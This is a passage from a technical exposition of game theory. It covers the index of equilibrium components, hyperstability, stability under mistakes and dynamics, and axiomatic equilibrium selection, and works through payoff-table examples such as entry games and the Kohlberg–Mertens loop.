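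Hauk and Hurkens had also asked whether an outside-option component can be hyperstable when the game's other equilibrium is strict. Under their assumptions, the component then has index 0 by the sum rule, so by Pahl and Pimienta's theorem it cannot be hyperstable.

The conjecture also holds in games with more players for the completely mixed equilibria covered by Pahl's first theorem. Those with index 0 disappear even when no duplicate strategies are added, so they aren't hyperstable.

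The conjecture remains open for finite games in general. A component of an arbitrary payoff table can contain equilibria with different outcomes, so there may be no single outcome to perturb with a low-probability chance move. Govindan and Wilson's construction still applies to such a component, but the number of duplicates may grow without limit as δ shrinks.

### O'Neill's theorem for games

O'Neill's full theorem lets us choose the fixed points of a nearby map and their indices. In 2026, Govindan and colleagues published a proof of an analogue for games.

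Let the components of a game have indices c₁, …, c_k, and fix ε > 0. Each component has a neighbourhood in which we may choose any finite number of completely mixed profiles. We label each chosen profile +1 or −1, so that the labels near the i-th component add up to c_i. Then we can change the payoffs of some equivalent game by at most ε so that its equilibria correspond exactly to the chosen profiles, with the labels as their indices.

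If a component has index 0, the set of chosen profiles near it can be empty, which recovers the zero-index half of Govindan and Wilson's theorem. We can also choose a pair of profiles anywhere in the neighbourhood, with labels +1 and −1. If the index is 3, we need at least three profiles. The proof follows the same outline as Govindan and Wilson's. It uses Hopf's theorem to approximate the best-reply correspondence by a map with the required fixed points, then builds a game whose best replies essentially follow that map.

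A variant of the entry game shows how adding a duplicate strategy lets a small bonus select an equilibrium in the middle of a component. When player 2 gets 1 from r and 0 from l after L, the Out segment has index +1, and bonuses for l and r select only its two ends. Now player 2 also gets a strategy that plays l with probability 1/3 and r with probability 2/3, with a bonus ε for using it when player 1 stays out. Player 2 then strictly prefers the new strategy when player 1 stays out, and player 1 strictly prefers to stay out against it. This pair of strategies is the only equilibrium of the perturbed game, and it corresponds to (0, 1/3), in the middle of the segment.

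O'Neill's theorem allows every integer as a label, but the theorem for games allows only +1 and −1. Pahl says it is unclear whether this restriction comes from the method of proof or from the nature of games. His result that every integer is the index of some isolated, completely mixed equilibrium suggests that a stronger theorem could hold.

Govindan and colleagues also show that if a component has positive index, there is a tolerance δ such that every generic game within δ of any equivalent game has an equilibrium of index +1 near the component. The components of positive index are exactly the minimal sets with this property. By contrast, some generic perturbations have only equilibria of index −1 near a component of negative index.

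### A loop of equilibria

Govindan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the game by Kohlberg and Mertens whose equilibria form a closed loop.

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **t** | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| **b** | 1, −1 | −2, −2 | 0, −1 |
| **m** | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

For player 1, t is always a best reply, m is also a best reply only if player 2 never plays L, and b is also one only if player 2 never plays R. For player 2, L is always a best reply, M is also a best reply only if player 1 never plays t, and R is also one only if player 1 never plays b.

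These conditions leave six segments of equilibria, which form a loop through the corners (t, L), (t, R), (m, R), (m, M), (b, M) and (b, L), in that order. On each segment, one player mixes two strategies while the other plays only one. The six corners give six different pairs of payoffs, so this component contains many outcomes. It is the only component, so its index is +1.

Small payoff changes alone can't make the game's only equilibrium the one in which player 1 mixes t and b equally and player 2 plays L. Against that mixture, player 2 earns 0 from L, −1/2 from R and −1 from M, so after a small change player 2 still plays L for certain at every nearby equilibrium. Player 1 will mix t and b against L only if indifferent between them, but then every other mixture of t and b close to the equal one is an equilibrium too.

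Govindan and colleagues therefore add a copy L′ of L. They give player 1 a bonus ε at (t, L) and (b, L′), and player 2 a bonus ε at (t, L′) and (b, L). Three further bonuses of ε, to player 1 at (t, M) and (t, R) and to player 2 at (m, L′), make m, M and R strictly dominated. The two-by-two game that remains has the structure of matching pennies. In its only equilibrium both players mix equally, and the index is +1. Since L′ is a copy of L, this equilibrium corresponds to the intended profile.

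If player 2's two bonuses move to (t, L) and (b, L′), both players want the same combinations. The game now has three equilibria. The equilibria (t, L) and (b, L′) are strict and each have index +1, and the equal mixture has index −1. In the original game they correspond to (t, L), (b, L) and the midpoint between them. The midpoint therefore has index +1 after one small change and −1 after the other, and in both cases the indices sum to +1.

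## Zero index compared with other tests of stability

Besides changes in payoffs, equilibria may have to survive players' mistakes or gradual adjustment toward equilibrium. A component of index 0 sometimes survives both, while a component with a nonzero index may fail when players adjust gradually.

### Mistakes instead of payoff changes

Eric van Damme published the following game in 1989, and Hauk and Hurkens reproduce it. Player 1 either stays out or goes in and chooses T or B. Player 2 chooses L, C or R.

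| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **T** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

The game after entry has three equilibria. (T, L) gives player 1 a payoff of 3, and each of the two mixed equilibria gives player 1 a payoff of 1.5. Van Damme argued that player 1 would give up a sure payoff of 2 only to reach (T, L), so player 2 should answer entry with L. This reasoning, called forward induction, favours (T, L) over staying out.

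The index selects the same equilibrium, (T, L), which is strict and so has index +1. The indices of all components sum to +1, so the only other component, where player 1 stays out and player 2 plays C with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, has index 0. This component isn't payoff-robust either. Suppose player 2 gets a small bonus for L when player 1 stays out. If player 1 always stays out, player 2 plays L. T and B can't both earn 2, so player 1 never mixes all three strategies. If player 1 sometimes plays T, L is better than C, and if player 1 sometimes plays B, R is better than C. Player 2 therefore never plays C, and without C player 1 enters with T, so no equilibrium remains near the component.

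Kohlberg and Mertens also proposed a test that perturbs strategies rather than payoffs. Each player must play every pure strategy with at least a tiny probability, as if by mistake. A closed set of equilibria is KM-stable if, for every choice of small enough minimum probabilities, the restricted game has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set inside it has this property.

The Out component of van Damme's game contains KM-stable sets. Suppose that player 1 must play T and B with probability at least 0.001 each. All of player 2's strategies earn 2 when player 1 stays out, so player 2's best reply depends only on the mix of T and B when player 1 enters. C is the best reply when T makes up between 1/3 and 2/3 of that mix, L when T's share is larger, and R when it is smaller. If player 1 raises the probability of T to 0.002, T's share is 2/3, and L and C are equally good. Player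 2 can then play L with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Against this mixture T earns exactly 2, so player 1 is willing to play T more often than the required 0.001.

If the minimum for T is 0.004 instead, player 1 raises the probability of B to 0.002, and player 2 plays L with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. Player 2's mistakes shift these numbers only slightly. One of the two profiles therefore always has an equilibrium nearby, and together they form a KM-stable set. Two similar profiles in which player 2 mixes C and R form another KM-stable set.

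When player 1 stays out, the bonus for L makes L better than C and leaves R as good as C. Player 1's mistakes can't make both L and R as good as C, because C weakly dominates an equal mixture of L and R. C earns 2 against both T and B, while the mixture earns only 1.5, so C is never worse than the mixture and sometimes better.

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. In the Out component, player 2's strategy is admissible only if it doesn't use both L and R. This leaves two separate segments, one where player 2 mixes L and C and one where they mix C and R. Mertens later proposed a stricter definition of stability, which requires the set to be connected and the signed count of nearby equilibria to be nonzero for generic small mistakes. Hillas and Kohlberg showed that both segments are stable in this sense too.

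A component of index 0 can contain two such sets because the indices of the equilibria near them can cancel. For generic mistakes, there is one equilibrium near the L–C segment, with index −1, and one near the C–R segment, with index +1. A payoff change can remove both equilibria together, but mistakes cannot.

The Out segment of the entry game fails even the KM test. If player 1 plays L by mistake with probability 0.001 and R with probability 0.0001, player 2 expects a payoff of 0.001 from l and 0.0003 from r. Player 2 therefore plays l, and player 1 enters.

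Robert Wilson replied to van Damme's example in 1997 that the problem came from applying admissibility first. He argued that one should first select a payoff-robust component and only then, if at all, use admissibility to choose among its equilibria. This procedure rules out the Out component in van Damme's game, but not in Hauk and Hurkens's game with the hexagon, where the Out component is payoff-robust despite its zero index.

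### A nonzero index with an unintuitive outcome

Hauk and Hurkens constructed another game in which even requiring a nonzero index instead of payoff-robustness doesn't select the forward-induction outcome.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **T** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| **M** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game after entry again has three equilibria. Player 1 earns 4 when player 1 mixes T and M equally and player 2 mixes L and C equally, 8/3 when both players mix all three strategies equally, and 1 at (B, R). Only the first equilibrium gives player 1 more than the outside option. Player 2 has many best replies to an equal mixture of T and M, but all of them give player 1 exactly 4, so player 1 can safely enter with this mixture. Forward induction therefore selects the first equilibrium.

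But T and M against L and C form a matching game, so this equilibrium has index −1 and the Out component has index +2. Both are therefore hyperstable. The Out component is more robust in one respect, because every nearby generic game has at least two equilibria near it. For example, if player 2 gets a small bonus ε for R after Out, one of these equilibria is (Out, R). In the other, player 1 plays T and M with probability about ε each, and player 2 plays L, C and R with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

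Adding Mertens's test doesn't help, because every component with a nonzero index contains a set that is stable in his sense.

### Gradual adjustment

Economists and biologists also study rules by which players change their strategies over time. A component is asymptotically stable under such a rule if play that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. Demichelis and Ritzberger show in *From evolutionary to strategic stability* that the index of every such component equals its Euler characteristic.

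McLennan defines the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a set's shape, as the index of the set's identity map. It is 1 for a point, a segment or any other convex set, by the sum rule. It is 0 for a loop, because a slight rotation leaves no point fixed.

The theorem covers every continuous rule with two properties: it never moves a player's strategy in a direction that lowers that player's expected payoff against the others' current strategies, and its resting points are exactly the Nash equilibria. One such rule moves every profile towards its image under Nash's map. At any profile that isn't an equilibrium, this movement raises some player's expected payoff against the others' current strategies. The other covered rules never lower that payoff, so mixing this rule into any of them creates no new resting points. All the covered rules therefore give a component its usual index.

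Stability links this index to the component's shape through the map that sends each nearby profile to where the rule takes it after a fixed time. For a short time, the map's index is that of the component. For a long time, the map sends a whole neighbourhood almost onto the component, and it can be deformed into a retraction onto the component, whose index is the Euler characteristic by commutativity. No fixed points cross the neighbourhood's boundary as the time is lengthened or the map is deformed, so the component's index equals its Euler characteristic.

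The Out segment of the entry game has Euler characteristic 1 and index 0, so it isn't asymptotically stable under any of these rules. For example, under the replicator dynamics from biology, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)(3q − 2) and q at the rate q(1 − q)p. This rule also has rest points that aren't equilibria, but McLennan notes that the theorem extends to such rules. If play starts at p = 0.01 and q = 0.65, p falls to about 0.008 while q rises past 2/3. Player 1 then prefers L, and play moves to (L, l). The same happens from any positive p, however small, if q starts close enough to 2/3.

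The Out components of van Damme's game and of the hexagon game also have Euler characteristic 1 and index 0, so they fail as well. No component passes in the game whose Out component has index +2. That component is convex, so its Euler characteristic is 1, and the mixed equilibrium has Euler characteristic 1 but index −1.

A component of index 0 can still be asymptotically stable if its Euler characteristic is also 0. McLennan discusses a family of games due to Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen. In the smallest game with such a component, three players each choose a or b, and everyone earns 0 if all three choose the same and 1 otherwise. In one equilibrium everyone mixes equally. In all the others, one player plays a for certain and another plays b for certain. These equilibria form a loop of six segments.

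If p₂ and p₃ are the other players' probabilities of playing a, player 1's advantage from playing a is 1 − p₂ − p₃. The displacement at the mixed equilibrium therefore has a Jacobian proportional to the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, whose determinant is 2. So the mixed equilibrium has index +1 and the loop has index 0. But all players receive the same payoff, which is highest on the loop, and McLennan shows that the loop is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics.

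Small payoff changes can still remove it. Suppose that whenever the other two players differ, player 1 gets a small bonus for matching player 2, player 2 for matching player 3, and player 3 for matching player 1. Starting from (a, b, b), player 3 switches to a, then player 1 to b, then player 2 to a, and so on round the loop. No equilibrium remains near the loop. Demichelis and Ritzberger make a similar point about the adjustment rule. If a component's Euler characteristic is 0, a slight change to the rule removes all the rule's resting points near the component. If the Euler characteristic isn't 0 and the component is stable under one of these rules, it contains a strategically stable set.

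Hauk and Hurkens also use the index to study a static evolutionary test due to Jeroen Swinkels. An equilibrium evolutionarily stable (EES) set is a minimal closed set of equilibria that small groups of newcomers can't dislodge if the newcomers play best replies to the population they have joined. If the forward-induction equilibrium passes this test on its own, its index is +1, because it is the only equilibrium among the strategies that are best replies to it. The Out component therefore has index 0.

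If the Out component also passed, Hauk and Hurkens could add strategies for player 1 that destroy every other equilibrium and are inferior replies to the Out component. The Out component's index would then have to be +1, a contradiction, so they conclude that only the forward-induction equilibrium passes. The proof assumes that every best reply by player 2 to that equilibrium gives player 1 more than the outside option.

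### Choosing equilibria by their index

McLennan proposes an "index +1 principle" for isolated equilibria, which combines a theorem with a hypothesis. The theorem is that an isolated equilibrium can be stable under a natural adjustment process only if its index is +1. The hypothesis is that people will not repeatedly play an isolated equilibrium that is not stable under any such process. McLennan finds support for it in experiments on games and markets with several equilibria, although none of these experiments was designed to test the principle, and he accepts that it may have exceptions.

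An index of +1 isn't sufficient for stability, though. In the matching game with three options, the equal mixture over all three has index +1, but Josef Hofbauer observed that it is unstable under all natural dynamics. Both players get the same payoff, which is 10/3 at this equilibrium. If both shift slightly towards the same option, their payoff rises above 10/3. No natural process lowers a shared payoff, so play can't return to the mixture.

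Roger Myerson arrived at a similar selection in 1996 by considering games that a society plays often. The society may settle on one equilibrium of such a game as a norm, and he called the equilibria that could become norms sustainable. Hofbauer formalized this by defining an equilibrium as sustainable if adding or deleting strategies that are inferior replies to it can make it the only equilibrium. In the simultaneous game after entry, (L, l) and (R, r) are sustainable and the mixed equilibrium isn't.

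Hofbauer conjectured that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1. Von Schemde and von Stengel proved this for two players, and Govindan and colleagues proved it for any number. The indices of all equilibria sum to +1, so if one equilibrium has index +1, the indices of the others sum to 0. One can then take a map whose fixed points are the equilibria and alter it outside a neighbourhood of that equilibrium to remove every other fixed point. Govindan and colleagues add strategies and payoffs that make the players' best replies follow the altered map. Every game with only regular equilibria has at least one sustainable equilibrium, because at least one must have index +1 for the sum to be +1.

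Some games have no component of index +1. Hauk and Hurkens's game, for example, has two components, with indices −1 and +2. Govindan and colleagues therefore extend the idea by selecting all components with positive index, which exist in every game. They justify this with an axiom that strengthens uniform hyperstability by requiring that every small perturbation of every equivalent game have an equilibrium near the selected set that the theory would also select. Components of negative index fail this requirement.

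Hauk and Hurkens had suggested the same rule, which selects staying out in their game, contrary to forward induction. They reply that if one rejects equilibria of negative index, the mixed equilibrium after entry is not a credible plan, so player 2 has no reason to infer it from player 1's entry.

### Axioms for a nonzero index

Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, start from principles of rational choice instead of dynamics. They consider rules that assign to every finite game one or more closed, connected sets of equilibria, called solutions, and impose three axioms on these rules.

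- **Backward induction.** For every game tree with the given payoff table, each solution contains a quasi-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's choice at every point in the tree is optimal even if the other players make small mistakes.
- **Dominated strategies.** Adding weakly dominated strategies doesn't change the solutions, provided that it leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.
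- **Irrelevant players.** Adding players (and duplicate strategies) that don't affect the strategic choices of the original players doesn't change the solutions for the original players.

The rule that selects all components with nonzero index satisfies these axioms. Conversely, for game trees with generic payoffs, any rule that satisfies them selects only components with nonzero index, once one removes duplicate pure strategies.

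In the entry game, backward induction alone does not exclude staying out, because (R, r) is an equilibrium after entry and makes Out optimal. Suppose we add a duplicate strategy X that stays out with probability 3/4 and plays L with probability 1/4. We can draw the tree so that player 1 first chooses between Out and a second stage, where player 1 chooses L, R or X and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing that choice. X earns at least 1.5 and R at most 1, so player 1 never uses R in the second stage. Player 2 therefore plays l, player 1 plays L and earns 3, and staying out at the start is no longer optimal. Since X is a duplicate, the Out segment can't be a solution of the original game either.

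The general proof uses the same idea. If a component has index 0, some fixed-point problem has no solution near that component. Govindan and Wilson add players and strategies so that a backward-induction equilibrium in the component would solve that problem.

The axiom about dominated strategies is the most controversial, because it conflicts with admissibility. Suppose player 1 has only one strategy and player 2 earns 2 from both Left and Right. We can add a strictly dominated strategy for player 1 against which player 2 earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right. Left then weakly dominates Right, but if we swap the 1 and the 0, Right weakly dominates Left. The axiom requires the same solutions in all three games, so a rule that satisfies it can't always exclude weakly dominated strategies.

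Govindan and Wilson therefore also study weaker versions of the last two axioms. An addition now has to preserve how the original players rank their strategies when others make small mistakes. In the example, player 2 must earn the same from Left and Right against the added strategy. With these versions, every solution in a generic game tree must contain a set that is stable in Mertens's sense, but its component may have index 0. The Out outcome of van Damme's game is therefore compatible with the weaker axioms and not with the stronger ones. (Small changes to the payoffs at the ends of its tree don't affect the earlier analysis, so we can take them to be generic.)

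Govindan and Wilson prefer the weaker axioms, because they regard admissibility as fundamental. Wilson's 1997 reply to van Damme had given it second place.

Both characterisations apply only to game trees with generic payoffs, in which the equilibria lead to finitely many outcomes. Govindan and Wilson report that, for these games, Pahl and Pimienta have extended their result on hyperstability from two players to any number, so a component is hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. They conjecture that this equivalence fails for some other finite games.
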